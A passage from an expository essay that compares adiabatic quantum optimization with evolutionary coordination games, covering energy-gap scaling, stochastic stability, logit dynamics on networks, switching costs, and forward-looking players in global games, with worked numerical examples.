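Adiabatic quantum optimization, which Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed in 2000, replaces temperature with quantum effects. Its basic unit is the qubit, which can be 0, 1 or a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. A mathematical object called the Hamiltonian determines the possible energies of a set of qubits. The state with the lowest energy is the ground state. To solve a problem, a programmer designs a Hamiltonian H_T whose ground state encodes the best solution. A simpler Hamiltonian, H_D, has a ground state that is easy to prepare, usually an equal superposition of all candidate solutions. The computer starts in that state and slowly changes from one Hamiltonian to the other:

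H(s) = (1 − s)H_D + sH_T, with s rising from 0 to 1

According to the adiabatic theorem, a system that starts in the ground state stays very close to it if the Hamiltonian changes slowly enough, so at s = 1 the computer should hold the solution. The speed limit depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next one up. *Bounding first-order quantum phase transitions in adiabatic quantum computing* (Werner, García-Sáez and Estarellas, 2023) gives the usual condition, under which the required time grows as 1/g², where g is the smallest gap along the way. If g is a thousand times smaller, the run takes about a million times longer.

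A small gap appears when two very different states both have energies close to the lowest in the system. If the states did not interact, their energies would cross at some value of s. A weak interaction keeps the energies apart, and the gap near the crossing is √(d² + g²), where d is the energy difference without the interaction. At the crossing, d is zero, so the gap is g.

*First Order Quantum Phase Transition in Adiabatic Quantum Computation* (Amin and Choi, 2009) explains why g can be so small. The starting Hamiltonian flips one qubit at a time, so the interaction between two solutions that differ in f qubits involves f flips and shrinks exponentially with f. If each flip contributed a factor of 1/10, the gap for solutions 10 flips apart would be about 10⁻¹⁰, and the required time would be about 10²⁰. At a first-order transition, the competing states usually differ in a large fraction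 of the qubits, so the gap shrinks exponentially with system size.

These crossings tend to occur when a local minimum is wide. Amin and Choi show that quantum effects lower the energy of a solution more when many nearby solutions have similar energy. As in simulated annealing, the system can therefore settle in a wide, mediocre minimum first and then have to move to a narrow, better one.

Jörg, Krzakala and colleagues measured the effect in *First-order transitions and the performance of quantum algorithms in random optimization problems* (2009), using random puzzles in which each clue specifies whether an odd or even number of three switches are on. They calculated the smallest gap, g, for small puzzles with a single solution and fitted it as 0.911 exp(−0.081N), where N is the number of switches. If the time grows as 1/g², every 100 additional switches multiply the time by about ten million.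 Ordinary algebra solves these puzzles quickly, so the difficulty comes from the method.

The same group simulated a puzzle with 2,049 switches and found hysteresis. When they started from the solution and slowly strengthened the quantum term, the system stayed in its original phase past the transition before jumping. When they started with a strong quantum term and weakened it, the system never reached the energy of the solution.

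### Gaps that stay open

First-order transitions do not always have exponentially small gaps. Laumann, Moessner and colleagues (2012), in *The quantum adiabatic algorithm and scaling of gaps*, study a ring of L magnets. Each magnet can point up or down, and has lower energy when it points the opposite way to its neighbours. The ring has two perfect alternating patterns, and a small external field can favour either. When the field changes sign, the favoured pattern switches abruptly.

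With an even number of magnets, changing from one pattern to the other means creating two mismatches and moving them around the ring until they meet and cancel. Creating them takes energy, and the gap is exponentially small. With an odd number, a perfect pattern cannot fit, so there is always at least one mismatch. Flipping one magnet at a time moves it around the ring without changing the energy, and this exchanges one pattern for the other. The gap then shrinks only as 1/L². The switch can therefore be fast even when the favoured state changes suddenly, provided that a chain of small steps connects the two states without a barrier.

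Laumann and colleagues also constructed a simple ladder of magnets on which the quantum method fails but simulated annealing succeeds. Quantum effects favour a large family of wrong states, and once those effects weaken, the system cannot leave these states in a reasonable time. Under simulated annealing, defects in the pattern of magnets drift and cancel out, so the time to reach a solution grows at most as L³, where L is the length of the ladder.

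Changing the path can also remove a transition. *Avoid First Order Quantum Phase Transition by Changing Problem Hamiltonians* (Choi, 2010) studies a network of 15 points in which the task is to pick the heaviest set of points with no links between them. The best set weighs 6, and 27 misleading alternatives weigh 5.4. The smallest gap was originally about 0.00001. Dividing all the weights by 10, while keeping the penalty for linked points the same, left the best set unchanged but raised the smallest gap to 0.145 and cut the estimated running time from about 8 × 10¹² to about 10⁴. Dividing by 50 gave a smaller gap than dividing by 10, and larger divisors also require more precise control of the hardware.

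This numerical evidence comes from one small network, but it shows that a bad result for one Hamiltonian does not mean every adiabatic method will fail on the same problem. Werner and colleagues likewise describe an earlier claim of general failure as contested, because there are several known ways to avoid tiny gaps. They also provide bounds that can be used to predict whether a local minimum will cause a transition, though the bounds are inconclusive for some problems.

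### How far the comparison with games goes

The comparison with simulated annealing is exact in games with a potential, because a population making logit choices follows the same kind of random process as the program. But an engineer chooses the cost function to represent what they want, while a game's potential reflects private incentives, so even perfect annealing can take a population to the worse equilibrium.

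Quantum optimization is only an analogy here. In both cases the system has to move between distant collective states, which usually takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. But a population is never in a superposition of conventions, and the quantum gap is not a difference in payoffs. A quantum system can also pass through a barrier without having the energy to climb it, so the barrier's width matters as well as its height. A population can cross only if enough people make choices that currently give them lower payoffs.

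The word "adiabatic" also has different implications in the two settings. A quantum system that changes slowly enough stays in its lowest-energy state, so in principle it switches at the crossing point. A large population that always chooses best replies switches only at the fold, however slowly conditions change.

Changing the path is possible in both settings, but an engineer can choose the starting state and the whole route, while a population starts from the convention it already uses. The odd ring has a closer counterpart in populations spread across space, where people at the edge of a large enough patch of New can switch one after another, and each gains immediately by switching.

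## Random deviations and the waiting time for a switch

Local search never leaves Old because nobody takes a step that leaves them worse off today. Real people sometimes do take such steps, by misjudgment or out of curiosity. If enough of them try New at about the same time, the population crosses into New's basin, and ordinary best replies complete the switch. Over unlimited time, the population switches repeatedly in both directions. The share of time it spends at each convention is fairly easy to predict. The wait for the first switch is harder to predict because it depends heavily on the population's size and on who interacts with whom.

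### Counting mistakes

Norman (2006), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, traces the standard method to Foster and Young (1990), Young (1993), and Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993). Suppose in every round each person plays the best reply to the previous round with probability 1 − ε and picks at random with probability ε. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as ε does.

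With 100 people and b = 0.25, New spreads by itself once more than 37.5% use it. To leave Old, at least 38 people must pick New by mistake in the same round, while leaving New requires at least 63 to pick Old by mistake. Each required mistake multiplies the expected wait by a factor of order 1/ε, so the wait grows as ε⁻³⁸ at Old and ε⁻⁶³ at New. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the second wait to the first grows without bound, and the population spends almost all its time at New. At ε = 0.1, the waits are about 10²³ rounds at Old and 10⁵⁵ at New.

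In general, leaving Old takes about N(1 − b)/2 mistakes and leaving New takes about N(1 + b)/2, where N is the number of people. New is therefore stochastically stable when b is positive, which is also when it is risk-dominant. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) proves that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria. The extra benefit e again does not affect which equilibrium is selected, so when b is between −e and 0, the population spends nearly all its time at Old even though everyone would be better off at New.

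This count treats every mistake as equally likely, an assumption that Bergin and Lipman criticised in 1996. Suppose people at Old err with probability ε² and people at New with probability ε. Each mistake at Old then counts double, so leaving Old takes the equivalent of 76 mistakes instead of 38. This exceeds the 63 needed to leave New, so Old becomes the stable convention. Norman also reports Lawrence Blume's defence that a fixed error rate gives the same selection as a large class of other noise models. Logit choice makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff, but it does not reverse the result here. When b is positive, someone who switches alone loses less by leaving Old than by leaving New, so the size of the losses and the number of mistakes both favour New.

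### The long-run distribution under logit choice

For logit choice, the long-run share of time in each state follows from a short calculation. Suppose people reconsider one at a time and look only at what the others use. Let k be the number of New users. The population moves from k to k + 1 when one of the N − k Old users reconsiders and picks New. It moves back when one of the k + 1 New users reconsiders and picks Old. In both cases that person sees k others using New, so New's advantage is

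a(k) = 2k/(N − 1) − 1 + b

and the odds of picking New are exp(βa(k)). In the long run, moves from k to k + 1 must be as frequent as moves back. If π(k) is the share of time with k users of New, this gives

π(k + 1)/π(k) = exp(βa(k)) · (N − k)/(k + 1)

Multiplying these ratios together, starting from k = 0, gives

π(k) ∝ C(N, k) · exp(β[a(0) + a(1) + … + a(k − 1)])

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people use New. In a large population this is roughly proportional to exp(−NβV/2), the formula given earlier, where V is the game's potential. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, which credits this process of logit revision to a 1993 paper by Blume, also gives the general result. In any game with a potential, the long-run probability of each combination of choices is proportional to the exponential of β times its potential, with the sign chosen so that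 higher is more stable.

### The wait for a first switch

To get from Old to New, the population has to pass through the states on the ridge between the two valleys. These states are rarer than those near Old by a factor of roughly exp(Nβ × climb/2), where the climb is the height of the ridge above Old's valley. The wait grows by the same factor. At b = 0 and β = 4 the climb is 0.163, so the exponent is about 0.33 per person. The factor is 26 for ten people and about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for a hundred.

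The wait is longer than the exponential alone, because a second factor multiplies it. If each person reconsiders once per unit of time on average, that factor is about 17 here. The wait for a complete switch is then about 500 units for ten people and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for a hundred, which is about 200,000 times the age of the universe if the unit is a year.

The exponential factor falls quickly as b rises:

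| b | Exponent per person | Factor for 10 people | For 100 people | For 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.327 | 26 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴² |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 5 | 7 × 10⁶ | 10⁶⁸ |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 1.5 | 49 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 114 |

A population of a hundred could plausibly switch at b = 0.2, while a population of a thousand would not switch until b was close to 0.25. A city would stay at Old almost until the fold at 0.266.

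Long-run selection and lasting hysteresis are therefore compatible. The long-run share of time depends on the difference in depth between the two valleys, while the wait depends on how far the population must climb to leave the valley it is in. At b = 0.1, a population of a thousand will eventually spend almost all its time at New, but if it starts at Old, the switch will take too long for anyone to observe.

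### Between the first rounds and the very long run

Since the long-run distribution describes such a population poorly, *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* covers the period before that distribution applies. It calls a probability distribution metastable if a population that starts from it stays close to it for a long time. It also bounds the time a population takes to get close to such a distribution from other starting points.

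The first case is a complete network, in which everyone interacts with everyone else and neither convention is better. The paper sums payoffs over all partners, whereas the two-convention game averages them, so β is 2N times the paper's precision. The time to reach the long-run distribution grows exponentially with N when β is above 2, the value at the tip of the cusp.

Yet a population with a clear majority soon becomes unanimous if choices are precise enough. The theorem requires β to be at least 16 ln N, or about 74 for a hundred people. At that precision, a lead of just over √(2N) is enough, so a hundred people divided 58 to 42 will very probably all end up with the majority's convention. The proof gives an upper limit of N⁴ individual revisions for this to happen, or a million per person. If β grows faster than ln N, the population then stays unanimous for longer than any fixed power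 of N.

The precision has to be this high because the theorem concerns exact unanimity, which a single deviation breaks. At β = 4 and b = 0, a population of a hundred at Old usually contains about two users of New, but the convention lasts far longer than the time between individual deviations.

### One mistake on a ring

The waits described so far are long because everyone responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that history largely determines play when matching is uniform in a large population. If people interact only with a few neighbours, the population can reach the risk-dominant convention quickly, whatever its history.

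Suppose the players of the two-convention game stand in a ring and each cares only about the two people beside them. Everyone uses Old, b = 0.2, and one person tries New by mistake. That person earns 0.2 instead of 1 and will probably switch back at the next opportunity. But each neighbour now has one contact using New and one using Old, so they would earn 0.7 from New and 0.5 from Old. If a neighbour reconsiders first and switches, there are two adjacent New users. Both prefer to stay with New because each has a New neighbour, and the Old users on either side of the pair now prefer New for the same reason. The cluster then tends to grow from both ends until it covers the ring.

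At β = 10, a person whose neighbours both use Old picks New about once in 3,000 revisions. In a ring of a hundred people, a mistake that grows into a lasting cluster occurs about every 50 time units, and the cluster's two fronts take about 65 more to meet on the far side, so the whole switch takes little more than a hundred units. If the same hundred people all interacted with each other, the exponential factor in the waiting time would alone be about 10⁴⁰. In a ring of a million, most people would switch no later than in the ring of a hundred, because clusters would start in many places at once.

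*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* proves bounds for the ring when β grows faster than ln N. If one convention is risk-dominant and two adjacent people use it, the whole ring very probably adopts it within a number of revisions proportional to N². That is on the order of N revisions per person, about the time a front needs to travel round the ring. If d people use it initially and no two are adjacent, the chance of failure is at most about 1/(2ᵈ + 1), which is a third for one person and about 3% for five.

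When the two conventions are equally good, the fronts wander with no preferred direction. The bound on the time to reach unanimity is then N⁵ revisions, and the chance that a convention wins depends almost entirely on how many people used it at the start, not on where they stood. A unanimous ring remains unanimous for about exp(β(1 − b)) revisions. This time doesn't depend on population size, because one mistake is enough to leave Old in a ring of any size.

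### How large a patch must be

On a grid where each person has four neighbours, a single mistake is usually not enough to cause a switch. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, consider people who adopt a new behaviour if at least two of their neighbours have done so. This is the best reply in the two-convention game when b is between 0 and 0.5. Without mistakes, no finite group can spread beyond the smallest rectangle that contains it, because anyone outside the rectangle has at most one neighbour inside it. But if someone just outside an edge adopts by mistake, their neighbours along that edge then have two adopting neighbours, and the behaviour can spread along the whole edge.

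Random deviations can also wear a patch away, so it must be large enough to grow faster than it shrinks. At b = 0.1, the first person in a new layer loses 0.4 by using New, and each person who follows gains 0.1. The total gain exceeds the loss only if the layer is more than five people long. In general, the length must exceed 1/(2b), so at b = 0.01 a square patch needs sides of more than 50 people. Clusters therefore help most when New has a clear advantage. Just past the crossing point, the required patch may be too large to form by chance in any reasonable time.

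*Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (So, Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) studies a related model in which people belong to a chain of local groups. Within each group, people compare payoffs and imitate each other, with occasional random changes, and neighbouring groups exchange members. On a short chain, the lifetimes of both conventions grow exponentially with its length, just as they grow with population size when everyone mixes. Once the chain is long enough to hold a critical cluster, the lifetime of the less favoured convention stops growing with length while that of the favoured convention keeps rising, so switching to the favoured convention takes less time than switching away from it.

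Even on a long chain, the wait grows exponentially with the number of people in each local group, because whole groups must switch to form a cluster. More migration also enlarges the critical cluster, and with enough migration the chain behaves like a single mixed population. Local interaction shortens the wait only if each person responds to few enough others that random deviations can switch a neighbourhood.

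### Which networks allow a fast switch

Montanari and Saberi turn this reasoning into a formula for general networks. In their calculation, people convert from Old to New one at a time. The difficulty of each stage is the number of links between the two camps minus New's accumulated advantage among those already converted. The best order of conversion makes the greatest difficulty along the way as small as possible. The formula repeats this calculation for each part of the network, treating everyone outside that part as already converted, and the barrier is the largest result. When noise is low, the wait grows exponentially with the barrier multiplied by the precision.

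On a ring, the best order converts neighbours in turn, and there are never more than two links between the camps. In a complete network, half the population has links to the other half whichever order one chooses. The results for large networks, with payoffs averaged over contacts, are:

| Network | Condition | How the barrier grows with N |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | b below 1 | in proportion to N |
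| Ring, grid or other short-range network | b above 0 | stays bounded |
| Grid with long links that quickly become rarer with distance | b not too large | at least as fast as ln N / ln ln N |
| Grid with many long links | b small | in proportion to N |
| Random network with k contacts each | b below 1 − 2/k | in proportion to N |

The waiting time depends more on how closely knit groups are than on how many contacts each person has. A random network in which everyone has ten contacts is sparse, but for any b below 0.8 the waiting time still grows exponentially with N, because any sizeable group has so many links to outsiders that a cluster of New users can't sustain itself. In the third network, New spreads easily through most of the population and stalls only at the end, in small, densely connected pockets that still use Old.

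These results describe the limit of very low noise. At a fixed level of noise, a large enough improvement in New makes the switch fast on many more networks. Young and Kreindler, in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, call diffusion fast if the expected wait until an innovation spreads widely has an upper limit that does not depend on network size. They prove that diffusion is fast whenever the payoff gain is large enough, regardless of the network's shape. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) note that this earlier proof covers regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of contacts, and prove a bound that holds for any network structure. Such a bound is useful because real networks are rarely known exactly and constantly change.

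The two-convention game on a complete network shows why there is no contradiction. At β = 4 the barrier disappears at a fold at b = 0.266, and above that value even a very large population switches without waiting for a rare event. A gain is "sufficiently high" in this game if it takes the population past the fold. The required b rises towards 1 as noise falls.

### Copying instead of best replies

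Clusters spread in these models because people at the edge work out which convention would give them a higher payoff, or at least tend to move towards it. The outcome can change if they copy others instead. In the simulations by Hwang and colleagues, logit choice blurs the boundary between two regions, and the whole space quickly converges to one convention. When people copy neighbours in proportion to how much better those neighbours do, boundaries stay sharp and separate regions can persist. Pure copying never introduces a convention that nobody nearby uses, so it cannot start a cluster.

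Copying can change which convention wins. In *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, Raducha and San Miguel (2021) simulated players on random networks, each starting with either action with equal probability. When players chose best replies, or copied a random neighbour with a probability that rose with the neighbour's payoff advantage, the risk-dominant action won. When they always copied their most successful neighbour, the payoff-dominant action could win, but only if each player had few enough links.

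The two-convention game suggests a reason. Suppose b = −0.2 and the extra benefit e = 0.5 comes only from one's own contacts. A New user surrounded by New users earns 1.3, while an Old user surrounded by Old users earns 1. Someone who copies the most successful neighbour may pick New even though Old would earn them more given their own mix of neighbours. The extra benefit doesn't affect best replies, because it doesn't depend on one's own choice, but it does affect copying, because it raises the payoff of the person being copied. In a complete network everyone receives the same extra benefit, so this effect disappears.

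The evidence on links is mixed, however. Raducha and San Miguel cite earlier work on rings, where the same copying rule favoured the payoff-dominant action only above a certain number of neighbours, the opposite of their finding for random networks. Their simulations also start from an even mixture, so they are weaker evidence about whether copying can move a population away from Old once it has settled there.

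### When switching costs shorten the wait

If changing conventions is itself costly, one would expect a population to stay at Old for longer. Norman shows that the opposite can happen. Suppose people switch deliberately only if they gain more than a cost c. In the two-convention game, nobody then moves as long as the difference in payoffs is no larger than c, which is the case for every share x between

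(1 − b − c)/2 and (1 − b + c)/2

Within this range, the population can rest at any division between Old and New.

In the example with a hundred people, b = 0.25 and an error rate of ε, a switch to New without switching costs required 38 people to choose it by mistake in the same round, since otherwise they would all go back in the next. With c = 0.25, the resting range runs from 25% to 50%. Once 25 people have tried New together, going back is no longer worthwhile for them. Further mistakes can then accumulate one by one over many rounds, and when more than 50 people use New, the rest follow deliberately. The switch now takes 51 mistakes instead of 38, but only 25 of them have to coincide. The wait therefore grows as ε⁻²⁵ instead of ε⁻³⁸. At ε = 0.1, it falls from about 10²³ rounds to about 10¹¹.

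Norman quotes a comparison with a mouse evolving into a bat. If a wing required ten mutations and anything less than a full wing were fatal, all ten would have to occur at once, but they could occur separately if each one produced a viable animal.

The same effect also makes a population leave New sooner, after 50 simultaneous mistakes instead of 63. New remains the long-run convention because leaving it is still harder than leaving Old. Norman proves the result for games with any number of actions in which players earn something only by matching, and for some related games. It can fail in other coordination games, where a cost that deters some people but not others may send the population towards a different equilibrium.

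The result also relies on errors being just as frequent when switching is expensive. Norman allows the error rate to fall as the cost rises and finds that the wait still shortens if the fall is not too steep. Under logit choice it is too steep. Suppose people subtract c from the payoff of whichever convention they are not using and then choose by the logit rule. An Old user who tries New must now overcome both the lower payoff and the cost, while the same person's return remains almost certain until the population reaches the resting range. With low noise, the exponent of the wait rises from Nβ(1 − b)²/4 to

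Nβ[(1 − b)² + 2c(1 − b) − c²]/4

for c below 1 − b. In the example with b = c = 0.25, this is an increase of more than half. Switching costs therefore speed up the change when deviations come from experiments or accidents that ignore the cost, and delay it when people weigh the cost every time they choose.

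## Players who look ahead

The populations described so far leave Old at the fold, or after a rare run of deviations, because people react only to what others are doing now or did recently. But someone choosing a convention for the next few years has reason to consider what others will use during that time. If b is rising and people expect Old to lose its users eventually, they won't want to be among the last to leave, so they might abandon it long before the fold. Hysteresis would then occur only when people don't plan ahead.

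### History against expectations

Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, distinguishes two views of how an economy with several equilibria ends up at one of them. One is that past events determine the outcome, and the other is that expectations do, because each equilibrium comes about if everyone expects it.

Krugman's example is a small country with two industries. Workers in the first always earn 1. In the second, productivity rises with employment, and the wage rises from below 1 when nobody works there to above 1 when everyone does. Economists in the tradition of Alfred Marshall assumed that workers drift towards whichever industry currently pays more, so the starting point determines where they end up. Krugman objects that workers would move gradually only if moving were costly, and that the starting point would not matter if moving were free. But workers who face moving costs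 should care about future wages as well as current ones, and future wages depend on where everyone else goes.

In the model, the cost of moving rises with the square of the speed at which labour moves. Let q be the present value of all future wage differences between the industries, and r the interest rate. Labour then moves at a speed c·q, where c is larger when moving is cheaper, and q changes at the rate rq minus the current wage gap. If each additional worker raises the gap by g, solutions of the form exp(λt) must satisfy

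λ² − rλ + gc = 0

When 4gc is less than r², λ is real. Only one path leads out of each starting point, so history determines which equilibrium the economy reaches. When 4gc is greater than r², the solutions oscillate, and the paths to the two equilibria form two interlocking spirals. Where the spirals overlap, the economy can reach either equilibrium, depending on what people expect. Expectations therefore matter more when people are patient, can move quickly and depend strongly on each other.

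The two-convention game behaves similarly. Suppose everyone uses Old, b is constant, and each person gets a chance to reconsider k times a year on average and must otherwise keep their convention. They discount future payoffs at a rate r. If one of them believes that all the others will pick New at their next opportunity, they expect a share 1 − exp(−kt) to be using New after t years. Averaged over the time this person will be committed, with later payoffs discounted, that share is k/(r + 2k). New is then the better choice if

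2k/(r + 2k) − 1 + b > 0, or b > r/(r + 2k)

With a discount rate of 5% and a chance to reconsider every two years (r = 0.05 and k = 0.5), a player who expects everyone to switch to New expects its average share to be 47.6%, and New is better when b is above 0.048. If the player expects everyone to stay with Old, New is better only when b is above 1. Between 0.048 and 1, both beliefs are self-fulfilling, so foresight makes an early switch possible but does not guarantee it.

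### When everyone knows that Old will end

Now let b rise slowly, and suppose everyone knows it will pass 1. Anyone who reconsiders after it does will pick New regardless of what others do. Someone who reconsiders shortly before can foresee this and should also pick New, since others will be switching during most of their commitment. People who reconsider a little earlier then have the same reason to switch, and so on backwards.

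At b = 0.5, with the same r and k, a person should choose New today if everyone who reconsiders a year or more from now will choose it. At b = 0.1, the others must start choosing it within about two months. The steps keep shrinking, and the argument stops near b = 0.05, where New is barely worth choosing even if everyone else begins to switch immediately.

This conclusion requires a long chain of reasoning. If b rises by 0.01 a year, moving the switch from b = 0.9 back to b = 0.1 takes more than a hundred steps, and each step assumes that people trust others to have carried out all the later ones. The conclusion also requires b to reach the point where New is better for a lone user. If everyone knows that b will stop at 0.9, the argument cannot start, and staying with Old remains self-fulfilling.

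### Global games

Uncertainty can supply the first step even when b never reaches an extreme value. In a global game, nature draws the payoffs at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with some error. One example is a stag hunt in which the players slightly misread the payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that players in games with two players and two actions also select the risk-dominant action as the errors vanish.

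Suppose people in the two-convention game choose New if their own estimate of b is above some cutoff. The result depends on what someone exactly at the cutoff believes about others. They have no reason to think their estimate is higher or lower than most, so they expect half the others to have higher estimates and choose New. With half the population at each convention, New is better exactly when b is positive. The cutoff must therefore be at b = 0, even if everyone's estimate is extremely accurate.

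History plays no part because everybody chooses once, at the same moment. But in a population that has used Old for decades, most of the people a newcomer will deal with have already chosen, and the newcomer's reasoning about what they ought to choose does not change what they are using.

### Drifting payoffs and rare chances to revise

Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, add this inherited population. In their model, a very large number of people meet in random pairs, and each gets occasional chances to reconsider, at rate k. Everyone can see the current payoffs and the current share x. In terms of the two-convention game, b takes a small random step each period, possibly with a trend, and can eventually reach the dominance regions, the extreme ranges in which one convention is better whatever others do.

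Anyone who reconsiders while b is very high must choose New. Someone who reconsiders when b is just below that range knows that b may soon rise into it and that others who reconsider then will choose New, so this person should choose New too. Repeating this argument extends the range in which everyone must choose New downward, and the range in which everyone must choose Old grows upward in the same way.

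If the edges of these ranges depended on b alone, the ranges would not meet. Suppose everyone uses Old and b is at the lower edge of New's range. Everyone reconsiders equally often, so half the partners a person meets while committed will have chosen before that person and half after. The earlier choosers all use Old. Half of the later ones will use New, since b is equally likely to be on either side of the edge when they choose. Only a quarter of all partners then use New, so choosing it is justified only if b is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, Old's range would stop at −0.5, and people's choices between −0.5 and 0.5 would be undetermined.

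Burdzy and colleagues close the gap by letting the edge depend on x as well, so that New needs a slightly lower b when more people already use it. A population at such an edge soon leaves it. If b rises slightly, everyone who reconsiders picks New, and the growing share of New users moves the population further from the edge. If b falls slightly, the share falls and the population moves away on the other side. Small changes in b may push the population back across the edge a few times before it keeps moving in one direction.

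The probability that New wins depends on how fast its share x can move each way. The share rises at the rate k(1 − x), because only Old users can switch to New, and falls at the rate kx. New therefore wins with probability 1 − x. If 10% use New, for example, a later chooser will use New with probability 90% and an earlier chooser uses it with probability 10%, so the average is 50%. The average is the same for every x, so the inherited share cancels out, and a person at the edge is indifferent when b = 0.

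Theorem 1 makes this precise for people who can reconsider very often. As k grows without limit, everyone must choose New if b is above zero by any fixed margin, and Old if it is below zero by that margin. The population starts switching as soon as b crosses the risk-dominance threshold, as quickly as people get the chance to reconsider. Random mistakes favour the same convention, but in a large, well-mixed population they take far longer to establish it.

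### A slowly changing world

Theorem 2 keeps k fixed and lets b change more and more slowly. People now meet the earlier choosers sooner, on average, than the later ones. If they discount future payoffs, they give more weight to the earlier choosers, so history still has some influence.

At the edge, New wins with probability 1 − x, and the share of Old users then shrinks as exp(−kt). Otherwise the share of New users shrinks at the same rate. The expected share using New after t years is therefore

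(1 − x)(1 − (1 − x)exp(−kt)) + x · x exp(−kt) = 1 − x + (2x − 1)exp(−kt)

Weighting each moment by the chance that the person is still committed and by the discount factor gives the average share

h(x) = (rx + k)/(r + 2k)

This is the function in Theorem 2. In the two-convention game, New's advantage at the edge is 2h(x) − 1 + b. Setting it to zero gives

b = r(1 − 2x)/(r + 2k)

A population in which everyone uses Old abandons it at b = r/(r + 2k). With b held constant, this is the lowest value at which the belief that everyone will switch is self-fulfilling. Once b can wander, staying with Old above this value is no longer an equilibrium.

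| Average time between chances to reconsider | Yearly discount rate r | Everyone leaves Old at b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 2 years | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 2 years | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | no weight on the future | 1 |

People who use New leave it at the same values with the opposite sign. With r = 0.05 and k = 0.5, the hysteresis loop is about 0.1 wide, compared with 2 for people who always choose a best reply to current behaviour. If people ignore the future completely, the formula becomes b = 1 − 2x, the border between the two basins in the original game. Only the ratio of r to k matters, so long commitments have much the same effect as impatience, and a patient society can keep an inferior railway gauge far longer than an inferior telephone app.

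### What the theorems assume

In both theorems, the length of a period goes to zero first. Suppose b has a standard deviation of 0.1 over a year and k is 0.5. In a day, b typically moves by about 0.005 and 0.14% of people reconsider. In an hour, b moves by about 0.001 and less than 0.006% reconsider. As periods get shorter, the random movement of b therefore becomes much larger than the effect of people who choose at the same moment. Without this step, a large group could reconsider at once, and any choice could be justified if they all made it. The game could then have several equilibria again.

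Very slow change also differs from no change. In Theorem 2, Burdzy and colleagues let the size of the changes in b approach zero, but b must still be able to reach both dominance regions, even if only in the very distant future. If b is fixed forever, both self-fulfilling outcomes are possible again.

In the variant where New's whole advantage comes from contact with other users, New has no dominance region, so the argument cannot start from New's side. Foresight therefore does not rule out permanent lock-in.

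Other assumptions matter less. Burdzy and colleagues show that Theorem 1 holds even if b tends to return to an average value, or if users of one convention reconsider more often than users of the other. It also holds approximately if most people have similar tastes. The prediction is less certain with more than two actions. Pauzner, Frankel and Stephen Morris proved that static games with many players and actions still have a unique outcome as observation errors vanish, but that outcome may depend on the details of the errors.

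The most doubtful assumption is that people can reason through so many steps and trust everyone else to do so. Someone who suspects that others respond only to current payoffs should expect them to stay with Old, and may sensibly stay with it too.

### Foresight can choose the worse convention

Even players with perfect foresight end up at the risk-dominant convention, which may not be best for everyone. The shared benefit e·x from wider use of New cancels out of every comparison above. With e = 0.5 and b = −0.2, New is payoff-dominant by 0.3. But even if everyone at Old believed that a general switch was beginning, the first players to switch could expect an average of only 48% of players to use New while their own choice was locked in. They would earn about 0.25 less than by keeping Old, so the switch would not begin.

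A population already at New fares worse with foresight than without it. Farsighted people abandon New when b falls to about −0.05, because each expects others to leave. By b = −0.2, each has given up 0.3. People who always choose a best reply to current behaviour would have kept New until b reached −1. Foresight removes the hysteresis that would otherwise help keep a population at its current convention, whether that convention is good or bad.

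### Large shocks and small steps

If people always reasoned their way to the risk-dominant convention, populations would switch back and forth whenever payoffs crossed a fixed threshold. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2019) think this is contrary to experience and look for conditions under which beliefs force a switch only some of the time.

In their model, each person sees how their own payoff has changed but not how much of the change is shared by everyone. One of their examples, restated in terms of the two conventions, shows why the size of a change matters. Personal differences lie within a narrow, known range, and with probability 0.2 a common shock of any size also hits everyone. Someone whose payoff from New rises by an amount within the personal range will mostly attribute it to their own circumstances. A person at the top of that range expects only 10% of people to have done better.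 If they think only those people will choose New, they should keep Old unless b is above 0.8.

If a person sees a rise too large for personal luck to explain, it must come from a common shock. They then cannot tell whether they gained more or less than others, so they expect half the population to have gained more. Someone at the cutoff in a global game holds the same belief, which makes New the only reasonable choice once b is positive.

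A large rise in b can therefore force a switch at a level where a series of small rises would have left Old defensible. Morris and Yildiz illustrate the reverse case with more realistic distributions. They compare two paths that take b from 0 to −0.3, in the units of the two-convention game, when nearly everyone starts at New. Nearly everyone stays at New if b declines smoothly, but if b holds up for a while and then drops suddenly, nearly everyone switches to Old and the population remains there. With these distributions, b alone forces a switch only above about 0.48 or below about −0.48.

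In *Crises*, people leave New after a sudden fall because the fall changes their beliefs about each other. Lag plays no part in this effect of speed. A large shock makes people less sure where they stand relative to others, whereas in the usual account of public events, a dramatic announcement coordinates people by giving them common knowledge.

Morris and Yildiz assume, rather than prove, that people keep an old convention after small changes. Where both choices are defensible, people in the model continue with what the majority did before. The effect of large shocks also requires extreme common shocks to be much more likely than extreme personal ones. If both follow normal distributions, the effect disappears, and people can defend the old convention all the way to b = 1 or b = −1. Morris and Yildiz acknowledge that personal shocks are usually far larger than common ones in economic data.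 Productivity shocks to individual firms have a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 0.02 for changes in national output. Taken literally, the mechanism would therefore apply only to exceptionally large common shocks.

### How fast people learn

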